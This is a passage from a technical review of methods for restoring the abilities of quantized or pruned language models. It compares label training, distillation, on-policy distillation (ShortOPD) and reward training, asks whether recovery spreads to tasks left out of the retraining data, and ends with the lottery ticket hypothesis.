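Label training restored the model perfectly as measured by cross-entropy, and distillation fell slightly short. Yet the label-trained model's probabilities were far from the parent's. If the held-back texts had been typical of what the parent writes, equal cross-entropy would have meant a KL divergence of zero. The parent's output must therefore have differed from its fine-tuning data, probably because of later stages of its training, and label training moved the student back towards that data. Xin and colleagues say that label training in effect adds another stage of post-training.

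A KL divergence of 0.004 limits the average total variation between the two models to about 0.045. By the ratio that Almeida Felicio measured, that would change the top choice for at most about 5% of tokens. Very small KL figures can be inaccurate. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that the standard function in PyTorch, a software library for training networks, underestimated KL divergence by 19% for one nearly lossless 8-bit model. An error of that size would not matter here, because the two results differ by a factor of nearly 80.

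The benchmark scores also favour distillation. LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems, and SciCode of scientific programming tasks.

| Model and test | Parent | 4-bit, no retraining | Label training | Distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Nemotron Super V1, AIME 2025 | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama Nemotron Super V1, GPQA-Diamond | 66.5 | 62.1 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
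| Nemotron Nano V2, AIME 2025 | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| Nemotron Nano V2, GPQA-Diamond | 64.0 | 59.0 | 56.9 | 62.7 |
| AceReason 7B, AIME 2024 | 73.0 | 69.4 | 62.1 | 71.7 |
| AceReason 7B, AIME 2025 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |
| AceReason 7B, LiveCodeBench | 54.3 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 53.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, GPQA-Diamond | 73.0 | 71.6 | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, SciCode | 33.0 | 30.5 | 25.8 | 32.3 |

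AceReason and Nemotron 3 Nano gained much of their ability through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For these two models, label training was worse than no retraining. Reinforcement learning normally leaves behind prompts but no model answers, so the team trained AceReason on text from the earlier fine-tuning stage. Label training on that text undid part of what the model had learned through reinforcement learning, and its AIME 2025 score fell 12.6 points below that of the 4-bit version without retraining. Distillation on the same text raised the score by 3.3 points because the targets came from the fully trained parent model.

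Reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, because label training also lowered the scores of Nemotron Nano V2, which Xin and colleagues class as shaped mainly by supervised fine-tuning. However, the two methods scored about the same on a vision-language model that had gone through a single stage of fine-tuning, though quantization had done that model little harm. The team also used the benchmarks themselves to pick the best of ten saved versions of each trained model, which inflates both methods' scores but does not explain the gap between them.

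A separate group found the same pattern at 3 bits in *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Rounding the weights of Qwen3-4B reduced its average on three mathematics tests from 82.9 to 0.8. Label training raised the average to 61.5, and distillation raised it to 73.6. The gap was much narrower for a smaller model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, which averaged 53.1 after label training and 55.5 after distillation. This may be because the labels were solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and R1-Qwen-1.5B had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. Label training therefore pulled it towards a source it already resembled, whereas Qwen3-4B had learned much of its reasoning through reinforcement learning. Distillation may also have an advantage because, as Lv and colleagues suggest, whole distributions give a smoother training signal than single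 labels.

### How ShortOPD works

All these experiments trained the student on fixed text. A model in use continues its own text, and after an early mistake it may face a situation that never occurs in the recovery data. On-policy distillation trains it in exactly those situations. *ShortOPD* applies the idea to Qwen3 models after pruning. In the main test, the researchers removed nine of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and repeated the following steps 710 times:

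1. The pruned model receives 64 prompts and writes eight replies to each, up to a length limit.
2. The frozen parent reads every reply. At each position, it computes the probabilities it would have given to the next token, but it writes nothing itself.
3. The program compares the two models' distributions at each position. It treats the parent's 100 most probable tokens separately and lumps all the others together.
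4. The program adjusts the pruned model's weights to reduce the average difference.
5. It updates the length limit, and the adjusted model writes new replies.

The method needs no reference answers and no grader. For the comparison in the third step, it uses a relative of KL divergence called the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

D = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q) / 2.

For student B in the three-token example, m is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and D is 0.096. D cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693, so a few tokens on which the models disagree strongly can't dominate the training.

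The length limit deals with repetition. With the limit fixed at 2,048 tokens, 55% to 75% of the early replies ended in a loop. The parent does not correct such loops because, once a phrase has repeated often enough, the parent also assigns a very high probability to its continuing, typically 99.997%. The average difference between the two models was therefore only 0.0014 on repeated tokens, compared with 0.051 on ordinary ones, so the student learned almost nothing from the repeated tokens. The training loss was lowest while the student was looping most.

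ShortOPD searches the end of each reply for a pattern of one to ten tokens that keeps repeating, and sets a target for the length limit:

- If more than 45% of recent replies end in loops, the target is 1.15 times the average length before looping starts, or the current limit if that is lower.
- If fewer than 20% do, and more than 10% reach the limit without looping, the target is 1.25 times the current limit.
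- In all other cases, the target is the current limit.

The new limit is 0.7 times the old limit plus 0.3 times the target, and stays between 1,024 and 2,048. Suppose the limit is 2,048, 60% of replies loop, and the average usable length is 800 tokens. The target is then 920, and the limit falls to about 1,710. In the actual run, the limit dropped to 1,024 early and returned to 2,048 as the loops disappeared.

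This adjustment saves time but does not improve the result. Training took 8.5 hours with the adjustable limit, compared with 11.1 hours at a constant limit of 2,048 tokens and 35.9 hours at 8,192. The run with the adjustable limit had the lowest average score of the three, though by less than two points, so the recovery comes from on-policy distillation itself rather than from adjusting the limit.

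### Fixed text or the student's own

*ShortOPD* compares the method with three kinds of offline training, all starting from the same pruned model and using the same prompts. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce reference answers. Sequence-level distillation does the same with answers the parent generated. Token-level distillation uses the reference answers but trains the model to match the parent's probabilities at each position.

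The written average below covers eight tasks. Four are tests of mathematics and programming, including GSM8K and HumanEval, and the other four are open-ended tasks that GPT-5.5 graded from 1 to 10. Multiplying the grades by ten puts them on the same scale as the test scores, but the lowest grade then counts as 10, so a model that fails completely still averages 5.

| | GSM8K | HumanEval | Written average | Multiple-choice average |
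| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | 88.10 | 75.00 | 75.17 | 76.66 |
| Pruned | 1.14 | 0.00 | 5.71 | 45.65 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.93 | 26.83 | 21.19 | 74.85 |
| Sequence-level distillation | 32.83 | 29.88 | 28.60 | 70.82 |
| Token-level distillation | 29.34 | 29.27 | 30.52 | 74.37 |
| ShortOPD, one epoch | 62.70 | 43.90 | 48.46 | 67.61 |
| ShortOPD, three epochs | 72.71 | 54.27 | 55.41 | 71.59 |

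Replacing the labels with the parent's probabilities on the same texts added 9 points to the written average. Letting the student write the texts added another 18. The first gain is less reliable. In Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode on, the parent's probabilities brought no benefit, since all three offline methods scored between 34 and 35.5, while ShortOPD scored 53.7.

The methods rank in nearly the opposite order on multiple-choice tests from their order on written tasks. Supervised fine-tuning regained 94% of the performance lost to pruning on multiple-choice tests but only 22% on written tasks. After one epoch, ShortOPD regained 71% on multiple-choice tests and 62% on written tasks. A team that used only multiple-choice tests would have judged the fine-tuned model almost fully recovered and ranked ShortOPD last. This is probably because multiple-choice scoring, like offline training, gives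 the model a fixed text and never makes it continue from its own output.

ShortOPD's lead on written tasks may partly come from training on more text. It learned from eight new replies to each prompt, while the offline methods apparently learned from one fixed answer, so it may have seen more text in the same number of steps. In *Right On Q*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison with Qwen3-1.7B at 2 bits per weight, using the same loss, starting point and number of training tokens for both methods. Training on the student's own text gave 69.4% on MATH-500, compared with 61.0% for fixed text, and 48.8% compared with 42.1% on a programming test. The two runs used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

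Another test on the same model gave a much smaller advantage. *OnlineQAT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that on-policy distillation beat the best offline method by 2.9 points at 3 bits but by only 0.4 points at 2 bits, where it lost on three of six benchmarks. The method changed both the form of the loss and the source of the text, and the paper says that its results can't separate the two effects. The benefit may also depend on what compression has removed. In *ShortOPD*, when compression narrowed the models' layers, whether or not it also removed a few, on-policy training beat token-level distillation by 6 to 9 points instead of 18.

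### Training with rewards

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text, but it needs no parent. A program checks each final answer and rewards the model if it is right. *ShortOPD* tests two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on 29,585 mathematics and programming prompts. After training with PPO, the pruned 4-billion-weight model scored zero on all four mathematics and programming tests. With GRPO, it scored 0.9% on GSM8K, 0.8% on MATH-500 and zero on both programming tests. With the same prompts, on-policy distillation reached 58.7% on GSM8K and 41.5% on HumanEval. In an 8-billion-weight model, PPO reached 14.8% on GSM8K but could not produce a working program.

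The main problem is that a badly damaged model almost never earns a reward. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and training makes each answer more or less likely depending on whether its reward is above or below the group's average. If every answer is wrong, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from the group. If the pruned model had a 1.1% chance of success on each attempt at a GSM8K problem, about 91% of groups of eight would contain no right answer. Training on the parent's probabilities corrects the model at every token, whether or not the answer is right.

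Rewards can help once another method has repaired most of the damage. When Lv and colleagues applied GRPO directly to their rounded R1-Qwen-1.5B, its average rose only from 10.4 to 10.8. When they used distillation first, GRPO raised the average from 55.5 to 56.8. With a better quantization method at the start, GRPO raised it from 56.5 to 58.5. The parent averaged 63.6.

However, a lack of right answers does not explain every failure. Zheng and colleagues started from a 2-bit model that already solved 41.4% of MATH-500. GRPO on mathematics problems lowered that score to 31.4%, and the score on a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions fell from 45.1% to 34.1%. On-policy distillation on the same problems raised them to 67.2% and 49.6%. The training problems may have been much harder than the test, which would again have made rewards rare, but the researchers did not examine this.

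Even when reward training raises a compressed model's score, that is weak evidence that the parent's behaviour has returned, because the reward depends only on the final answer. Reward training may be more useful for teaching a model new skills at the precision it will run at. *QATFactory* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained with simulated 4-bit rounding throughout reinforcement learning scored 2.7 points higher on five mathematics tests than one quantized after ordinary reinforcement learning.

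### The limits of matching the parent

Distillation trains the student to match the parent only on the inputs used in training. Xin and colleagues tested how much the inputs matter by distilling the 4-bit AceReason on equal amounts of different text. Quantization had lowered its average over three tests from 63.6 to 60.0. Distillation on fine-tuning data raised it to 62.3, and distillation on text that the parent had generated without any prompt raised it to 61.1. Distillation on random sequences of tokens left it almost unchanged, at 60.1. On-policy distillation has the same limitation, because the prompts determine which situations the student encounters. ShortOPD restored little mathematical ability when its prompts contained no mathematics.

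A smaller model may also be unable to copy everything. The 4-bit models in Nvidia's study had as many weights as their parents, which probably helped them match so closely. In *ReCal*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the weights of Qwen3-8B and compared the pruned model's predictions with the parent's on answers the parent had written. One fifth of the tokens accounted for more than 80% of the divergence. On these tokens, the average KL divergence was 2.110 after pruning, 0.705 after fine-tuning on the parent's answers and 0.627 after on-policy distillation. The model's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 2.2% to 36.8% and then 41.7%, compared with 61.4% for the parent.

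Part of the remaining gap depended on which weights Jiang and colleagues removed. When they chose them to protect predictions on the worst-affected tokens, the same training reduced divergence on those tokens to 0.470 and raised AIME accuracy to 48.5%. Longer training might also have helped, since the on-policy stage lasted only 200 updates. ShortOPD's average was still rising after three epochs, although the gain fell from 5.0 points in the second epoch to 2.0 in the third.

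When the student cannot match the parent exactly, the choice of loss affects which errors it makes. The forward divergence, KL(p‖q), mainly penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens the parent favours. The reverse divergence, KL(q‖p), mainly penalises it for giving too much to tokens the parent considers unlikely. Suppose the parent gives 0.49 to each of two good tokens and 0.02 to a bad one, and the student can only spread its probability evenly over all three or put 0.96 on one good token and 0.02 on each of the others. The forward divergence is 0.32 for the even spread and 1.24 for the concentrated choice, so minimising it selects the even spread, even though that gives the bad token a third of the probability. The reverse divergence is 0.68 for the even spread and 0.58 for the concentrated choice, so minimising it selects the concentrated choice, even though that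 gives one of the good tokens only 0.02.

*TempQuant* (2026) describes a simple case of this conflict. The student can change only its sampling settings, such as the temperature, and the two forms of KL require opposite changes on tokens where quantization has altered the ranking. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the choice of KL mattered less than whether the parent supervised the student at all. On-policy training raised the student's MATH-500 score from 41.4% to 63.0% with reverse KL, 66.2% with forward KL and 67.2% with a mixture.

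A close match on each token does not guarantee similar results on long answers, because small differences add up. Jiang and colleagues apply a standard result from information theory. If D is the total KL divergence over a whole answer, averaged over the parent's answers, then

student's chance of a right answer ≥ parent's chance − √(D/2).

At 0.004 per token, an answer of 100 tokens has a D of 0.4, so the student's chance could be as much as 45 percentage points lower. At 500 tokens, D is 2 and there is no longer any guarantee. The real loss is usually much smaller than this worst case, as Nvidia's benchmark scores show, but an engineer can measure it only by testing long answers.

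A student that matches its parent also copies its faults. For example, the parent assigns high probability to continuing a repetitive loop, and Jiang and colleagues warn that it may do the same for the next step of an argument that has already gone wrong. A student can therefore reason poorly even when its divergence from the parent is low on text the student wrote. A better teacher might reduce these faults, but it also gives the student a different distribution to match. When Xin and colleagues distilled the 9-billion-weight Nemotron Nano V2 from a 12-billion-weight relative, it scored 69.8 on AIME 2025, compared with 71.5 when distilled from its own parent. They suspect that adapting to a different model's distribution takes more data than returning to the original one.

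## Does retraining on some tasks bring back the ones left out?

The most direct way to test what recovery training restores is to leave a task out of the recovery data and see whether the model regains it. If it does, the training has probably repaired something that the trained and untrained tasks share. If only the trained tasks come back, the training has mostly fitted the model to its recovery data. Researchers first ran this test in the 1980s on very small networks. Two recent studies repeated it on language models and got apparently opposite results.

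### Retraining on half the words

Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, wanted to explain why some patients with reading disorders who practise reading certain words also improve on words they haven't practised. After a fall damaged his brain, a postal worker known as EE could no longer reliably get from a written word to its meaning. The psychologists Coltheart and Byng had him practise half of 54 common words that he had misread. His accuracy rose from 44% to 100% on the practised half and from 44% to 85% on the other half. A word's spelling gives almost no clue to its meaning, so it is hard to see why practising some words should help with others. Some other patients improved only on the words they practised.

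Plaut looked for the same pattern in a network that had learned to turn the letters of 40 short words into meanings, each described by 68 features. One set of connections led from the letters through an intermediate layer to a rough version of the meaning. A "clean-up" loop then adjusted it until it matched the meaning of a particular word. Plaut damaged the network in one of two places, cutting either 50% of the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units or 30% of the connections leading out of the letter units. Either way, the damaged network read only about 20% of the words correctly.

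He then retrained it on 20 of the words and tested it on all 40, making sure both halves started with about the same score. After damage to the clean-up loop, the trained words passed 90% within 20 rounds of training, and the untrained words rose from 20% to 68%. The untrained words improved 61% as much as the trained ones. After damage near the letters, the trained words needed more than 40 rounds to pass 90%, and the untrained words did not improve. These figures are averages over 20 random cuts in each place.

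Plaut argues that learning carries over between words when they need similar changes to the same weights. Words with similar meanings need similar clean-up, so a correction that helps with "cat" will probably help with "dog". The connections near the letters have a much less regular task, because words such as "cat" and "cot" look almost the same but mean different things. A change there that helps with one is no more likely to help than to harm the other. Damage to the connections between the intermediate layer and the meaning units, where the patterns are partly organised by meaning, gave a result in between, with the untrained words improving 24% as much as the trained ones.

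The choice of retraining words also mattered. In another simulation, Plaut created 100 artificial words by randomly altering one typical meaning, slightly for half of them (the typical words) and heavily for the rest (the atypical words). Retraining on atypical words helped the untrained words more than retraining on typical words did, mostly because retraining on typical words made performance on the untrained atypical words worse. Plaut compares the words to scattered points, where the outlying points average out near the centre but the average of the central points is far from any outlier. The simulation used only one category of artificial words, so it doesn't establish a rule for choosing recovery data, but it suggests that data consisting of ordinary cases may harm performance on unusual ones.

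### Why relearning can spread

Hinton and Sejnowski noticed this effect in 1986. *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (Hinton and Plaut, 1987) showed that it occurs even when the items are unrelated. Hinton and Plaut taught a network 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary strings, so knowing some pairs did not help predict the others. They then damaged what it had learned by teaching it five new pairs. When they retrained it on half of the original pairs, or even a tenth, the rest at first improved almost as much as the retrained pairs.

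Each pair depends on many weights, and each weight serves many pairs, so retraining on some pairs pushes the weights back towards the values that suited all of them. Hinton and Plaut explain this geometrically, but for a very simple network it also follows from a short calculation. Suppose a single output unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and that it has learned the right outputs for two inputs, a and b. Random damage then changes the weights by a vector g, which makes the output for a wrong by g·a and the output for b wrong by g·b. (The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up.) A small training step on a alone changes the weights by −ε(g·a)a, where ε is the step size. Averaged over all directions that the damage could have taken, half the squared error on b changes by

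−ε σ² (a·b)²,

where σ² is the variance of the damage to each weight. This is never positive, so training on a helps b on average unless the two inputs are perpendicular, in which case it does nothing.

The size of the benefit depends on what the inputs have in common. If they are long random strings of zeros and ones, the improvement on b averages about a quarter of the improvement on a, however long the strings are, because no entry is negative and so all the strings point in roughly the same direction. With random entries of +1 and −1, the strings share no direction, and the improvement on b averages only about 1% of the improvement on a for strings of 100 entries. The amount of damage affects both improvements equally, so it doesn't change these ratios. Hinton and Plaut had first assumed that the damage needed to be small, but found that only its random direction mattered.

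Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, found that training on new material can also help. They damaged a network of the same size by adding random noise to its weights, taught it five new, unrelated pairs, and tested it on the original 100. Performance had improved in 65% of 380 runs after one round of training and was still better in more than half after 50 rounds. The noise moves the weights in a random direction, and in a space with one dimension per weight, a step towards almost any independent target undoes a little of that movement. When the damage instead came from learning other pairs, which does not move the weights in a random direction, performance was better in 63% of runs after one round but in fewer than half after the fifth. The researchers counted how often performance improved, not by how much.

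Compressed models don't fit this description exactly. A pruned network can't move its missing weights back to their old values, and a quantized one rounds its weights again at every calculation, so retraining has to compensate for the damage rather than reverse it. But Plaut's condition still applies, so training on one task will help another only if both require similar changes.

### Old learning or ordinary generalisation?

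A model's score on items left out of retraining can rise even if no old learning has returned. A student who revises some forgotten French verbs may remember others, but may also work out a rule that would have helped a complete beginner. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) uses "recovery" only for improvement that depends on the original learning, and "generalisation" for improvement that does not. It reports that networks with hidden units (units between the input and output layers) can show recovery without any generalisation. The amount of recovery also varied with how far the weights moved back towards their original values.

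With random pairs, generalisation can't help a network produce the right answers, but a falling error still does not always mean that those answers are returning. Hinton suggested to Harvey and Stone that new training might just make a network's outputs less extreme, which would lower the squared error without bringing back any particular pair. Plaut's word test is less open to this objection because it counts a word as correct only if the output is close to the right meaning and clearly closer to it than to any other.

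Results from language models are harder to interpret because programming and mathematics overlap. If training on programs improves a pruned model's mathematics, the model may have regained the ability it had before pruning, or it may have learned skills from the programs that would help any model. The obvious control is to give the same training to a similar model that never learned mathematics and subtract its improvement from the pruned model's. Neither of the language-model studies below included this control.

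### Two studies that seem to disagree

Xin and colleagues at Nvidia tested whether their distillation method needs data from every subject. Their parent model was AceReason 7B, which specialises in mathematics and programming. They rounded it to 4 bits and distilled it on text about mathematics, text about programming, or both:

| Test | Parent | 4-bit, no retraining | Mathematics only | Programming only | Both |
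| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 73.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 71.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 63.5 | 58.7 | 61.7 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 54.3 | 52.0 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 53.3 |

Retraining on programming text alone raised the AIME 2025 score by 3.3 points, the same gain as from both subjects together. On AIME 2024, it produced 70% of the gain from both. Mathematics text alone produced 85% of the gain in programming. Xin and colleagues conclude that the parent model's probabilities carry knowledge across subjects.

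The gains are small, though. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a gain of 3.3 points means the model solved about one more problem each time it took the test, averaged over 48 attempts. Distillation on random tokens also raised the AIME 2025 score, from 58.7 to 60.0, while slightly lowering the other two scores, so chance may account for about a point of any change. The team also picked saved versions by their test scores, so mathematics results influenced which version of the programming-only model it chose. Some transfer is still likely, because scores improved on all three tests.

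The choice of recovery data mattered more for a larger Nvidia model, Nemotron 3 Nano. Distillation on the parent's answers to its reinforcement-learning prompts improved four of five test scores but lowered the AIME 2025 score from 85.0 to 82.7. Adding the parent's earlier fine-tuning data raised the AIME score to 87.9.

Leaving out a subject did much more harm in *ShortOPD*, which removed nine layers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and then retrained it with prompts covering mathematics, programming and general tasks. The researchers repeated the retraining three times, each time replacing one kind of prompt with more of the other two, so the numbers of prompts and training steps stayed the same. The table compares each test score with and without the prompts most relevant to it. The last column shows how much of the improvement from the full set of prompts remained when the relevant ones were missing.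 The last four rows are grades from 1 to 10.

| Test | Prompts left out | Pruned | All prompts | Without them | Share of gain kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 1.14 | 62.70 | 8.04 | 11% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 1.60 | 42.00 | 6.00 | 11% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 0.00 | 43.90 | 0.61 | 1% |
| MBPP | Programming | 0.00 | 49.81 | 2.33 | 5% |
| Alpaca instructions | General | 1.14 | 4.68 | 3.01 | 53% |
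| Question answering | General | 1.00 | 2.04 | 1.51 | 49% |
| Summaries | General | 1.06 | 7.94 | 5.41 | 63% |
| MT-Bench conversations | General | 1.09 | 4.28 | 3.15 | 65% |

Without programming prompts, the model solved one of the 164 HumanEval problems, compared with 72 after training on all the prompts. Without mathematics prompts, it regained only about a ninth as much on both mathematics tests as it did with all the prompts. The general tasks recovered better when they were left out. With only mathematics and programming prompts, the model regained about half to two thirds as much on them as it did with all the prompts. On-policy distillation in the comparison with reward training also used only mathematics and programming prompts and gave almost the same grades on the general tasks, so this result is probably not due to chance.

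Training on one subject could also improve scores in another that had its own prompts. Leaving out mathematics lowered the HumanEval score from 43.90 to 28.66, even though the model then trained on more programming prompts. Leaving out general prompts lowered MATH-500 from 42.00 to 28.80 but raised HumanEval to 48.17. Each set of prompts was run only once, so small differences such as that HumanEval gain may be noise.

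The programming scores may overstate the loss. A model that had regained most of the skill but formatted its answers incorrectly would still score zero. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, function calling failed in much this way after pruning and returned quickly with training. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt could show whether the model trained without programming prompts was closer to writing working programs than its score suggests.

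### Does the amount of damage explain the difference?

The natural explanation for the conflict is that one correction can repair light damage across tasks, but heavy damage needs repair task by task. Rounding changes every weight a little but leaves every step of the computation in place. The 4-bit AceReason still had 92% of its parent's AIME 2025 score before any retraining, so small adjustments might improve all tasks at once. The pruned Qwen model had lost nine consecutive layers and 99% of its parent's GSM8K score. Retraining would have to create new ways to do the missing layers' work, and those might well differ between solving word problems and writing programs.

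The older experiments count against this explanation in its simple form. In Plaut's experiments, two kinds of damage lowered the score equally, but retraining improved untrained words much more after the kind that cut a larger share of the connections it targeted. In Hinton and Plaut's analysis, the amount of damage made no difference to how much improvement spread, although that analysis covers random damage to a simple network and may not apply to pruned language models.

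In *ShortOPD*, pruning reduced scores on general tasks almost to the lowest possible grade, and scores on mathematics and programming almost to zero. The general abilities still partly returned without training on their own prompts, so heavy damage doesn't always require repair task by task.

The skills that the tasks share explain this better. After pruning, most of the model's replies got stuck in repetition. A model that learns to stop repeating itself while solving equations will also write better summaries, since any long reply requires avoiding repetition. Correct Python syntax and multi-step arithmetic are much more specialised, and a model can write a good summary without either. This resembles Plaut's account, with fluent writing playing the role that clean-up plays there. It also fits the Nvidia result. Solutions to programming problems often involve calculation and step-by-step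 reasoning, so "programming only" data may still have trained much of what AceReason needs for mathematics.

The amount of damage may still matter, because a badly damaged model needs to repair more specialised skills as well as the common ones. Rounding to 2 bits badly damaged Zheng and colleagues' version of Qwen3-1.7B. Distillation on mathematics problems then raised its MATH-500 score by 25.8 points, but its score on broad exam questions by only 4.5. Some of the benefit spread to other subjects, but most of it stayed in mathematics, although the model had different amounts of room to improve on the two tests.

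The language-model studies can't settle the matter because they differ in almost every other respect too:

| | 4-bit AceReason | Pruned Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent's training | Specialised in mathematics and programming | General instruction following |
| Compression | All weights kept, most stored in 4 bits | A quarter of the layers removed |
| Mathematics score left before recovery | 92% of the parent's (AIME 2025) | 1% of the parent's (GSM8K) |
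| Recovery text | Existing solutions | The student's own replies |
| Amount of recovery text | About 800 million tokens | About 250 million tokens |
| Subjects left out | One of two | One of three |
| Model tested | Best of ten saved versions | After a fixed 710 steps |

Any of these could affect how far recovery spreads. For example, AceReason's specialised training may have made its mathematics and programming rely more on shared reasoning skills than a general model's do. It also trained on about three times as much text, which gave weak benefits more time to build up.

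### The missing experiment

A proper test would start from one parent model and vary the type and amount of compression separately. Qwen3-4B would be a good choice because earlier studies have found suitable settings. Lv and colleagues' 3-bit rounding hurt its math performance about as much as removing nine layers did, although it removed no weights. Removing four layers left the Instruct version with more than half of its GSM8K score, and gentler quantization could be tuned to do similar damage. This would give four compressed models, one lightly and one heavily damaged by each method.

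Researchers would then distil every model on the same number of tokens, once with all subjects and once more for each subject, with that subject left out. To measure the result, they could adapt the procedure in *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007), in which a network learns two sets of associations and partly forgets both. The experimenter measures the error on one set, retrains the network on the other until it performs as well on that set as it did before forgetting, and measures the first set again. The drop in error on the first set is the "free lunch". For compressed language models, the useful figure would be a subject's improvement when its data is left out, divided by its improvement when its data is included.

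If the amount of damage matters most, this share should be high for both lightly damaged models and low for both heavily damaged ones. If removing layers is the problem, recovery should spread widely after 3-bit rounding and hardly at all after pruning, even when the starting scores are equal. If the overlap between tasks matters most, the share should vary more between pairs of subjects than between the four models.

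Several controls would make the results easier to interpret. Distilling on random tokens would show how much scores rise without useful data. Giving the same training to a model that had never learned the missing subject would distinguish recovery from generalisation. The researchers would also need to search the remaining data for hidden examples of the missing subject, such as calculations within programs, and choose the final version of each model without looking at its score on that subject.

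### Choosing recovery data by damage

If recovery spreads only partly, the choice of recovery data becomes a question of coverage. *PASER*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, selects examples according to what pruning has damaged. It first sorts a large set of instructions into groups with similar meanings, on the assumption that each group exercises a different capability. Then it runs the parent and the pruned model on the reference answers in each group and measures how far their predictions differ, using the same Jensen–Shannon divergence as ShortOPD. Each group receives

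examples for group k = total examples × (divergence of group k / sum of all groups' divergences).

If the total is 10,000 examples and three groups have average divergences of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30, the groups receive 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 examples. Within each group, the method gives priority to examples on which the two models differ most, with a small penalty for length. Doubling an example's length from 100 to 200 tokens lowers its priority by about 13%.

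A filter then removes examples that might conflict with those already chosen. In its basic form, it rejects an example if two of its concepts are already in the selection but have never appeared there together. This may catch some contradictions, but it also excludes new combinations. If the selection contained one example about triangles and another about Python, the rule would reject a Python program that calculates the area of a triangle. Such examples may help recovery spread from one subject to another.

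The researchers removed 25% of a model with LLM-Pruner, then trained it on different selections from the Alpaca instruction dataset. The commonsense column shows the pruned LLaMA 2 7B's average score on seven multiple-choice tests. The unpruned model averaged 62.9%.

| Recovery data | Commonsense | GSM8K | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.8 | 44.3 | 3.4 |
| All of Alpaca | 35.6 | 46.5 | 7.8 |
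| Random selection | 47.7 | 45.8 | 6.2 |
| Nuggets, the best rival selection method | 58.7 | 47.1 | 11.8 |
| Selection by damage | 61.1 | 49.4 | 14.4 |

Selection by damage gave the best result in every column. When models were pruned in three other ways, it also beat the rival methods on average commonsense scores. But the comparison with the full Alpaca set is suspect. Training on all of it left the model with a commonsense average of 35.6%, which is what guessing would produce, and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 20 to 736. A model that predicts text so badly could not solve 46.5% of GSM8K, so the columns must come from different runs or settings. *PASER* attributes the collapse to irrelevant and conflicting examples. A failed training run seems at least as likely, since LLM-Pruner's developers recovered a similar model with about 50,000 examples.

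The mathematics results also leave it unclear how much of the unpruned model's ability the training restored, because the table of results doesn't include that model's score. If these results also come from LLaMA 2 7B, the pruned model's 44.3% on GSM8K is three times the 14.6% that Meta reported for the unpruned model. Different prompts could account for some of this difference, but hardly all of it.

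Tests that disabled one part of the method at a time are more informative. Taking equal numbers of random examples from each group, instead of selecting by damage, lowered the commonsense average by 0.3 to 1.6 points, depending on how the model was pruned. Removing the filter for conflicts lowered it by 0.7 to 2.4 points, which was the larger drop in three of the four cases. Directing the data towards damaged capabilities therefore helps, but it accounts for only part of the method's advantage.

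*PASER* derives a limit on how far its selection of training data can fall short of the best possible one by assuming that training on one group of examples has almost no effect on the capabilities of another. The programming and mathematics results from Nvidia contradict this assumption, as do the results on general tasks in *ShortOPD*. If one kind of data can repair several capabilities, the best selection may favour that kind even when its own capability has suffered little damage. A method that divides data by damage alone would not account for this wider benefit.

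Selection also can't supply examples that the original collection lacks. If Alpaca contained no examples of some capability, the method would form no group for it, measure no damage to it and assign it no data. An ordinary instruction set may contain few refusals of harmful requests, for example. The engineer would have to know in advance that the capability mattered and add examples of it, or rely on training on other capabilities to restore it.

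## Are recovered abilities inherited or learned afresh?

A recovered model's abilities can come from the weights that survived compression, the examples in the recovery data or, in distillation, the parent's output probabilities. The source matters most for abilities that nobody tests, because surviving weights may preserve behaviour that never appears in the recovery data, whereas a model that learns afresh can acquire only what its training covers.

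The obvious test is to keep the small network's shape, replace the surviving weights with random ones, and train it. If this network does as well as the recovered model, the inherited values weren't needed. By the mid-2010s, researchers had run versions of this test on image classifiers and usually reported that the inherited weights did better.

### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked why engineers bother to train a large network if a small one will do. The usual answer was that the sparse networks left by unstructured pruning learn slowly and poorly from random weights. Frankle and Carbin found an exception with the following procedure:

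1. Give a network random starting weights, θ₀.
2. Train it for j steps, which turns the weights into θⱼ.
3. Remove the p% of weights in θⱼ that are closest to zero, and record the choice in a mask m, which has a 1 for every weight that stays and a 0 for every weight that goes.
4. Set each surviving weight back to its value in θ₀. This gives m ⊙ θ₀, where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries.
5. Train the smaller network, keeping the mask fixed.

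Suppose a network has four weights that start training at (0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5) and end at (0.9, −0.05, −0.7, 0.1). Removing half of them gives the mask (1, 0, 1, 0), and the reset network starts from (0.3, 0, 0.2, 0). In most of their experiments, Frankle and Carbin repeated these steps, removing about 20% of the remaining weights each time, so seven rounds leave about 21% of the original weights.

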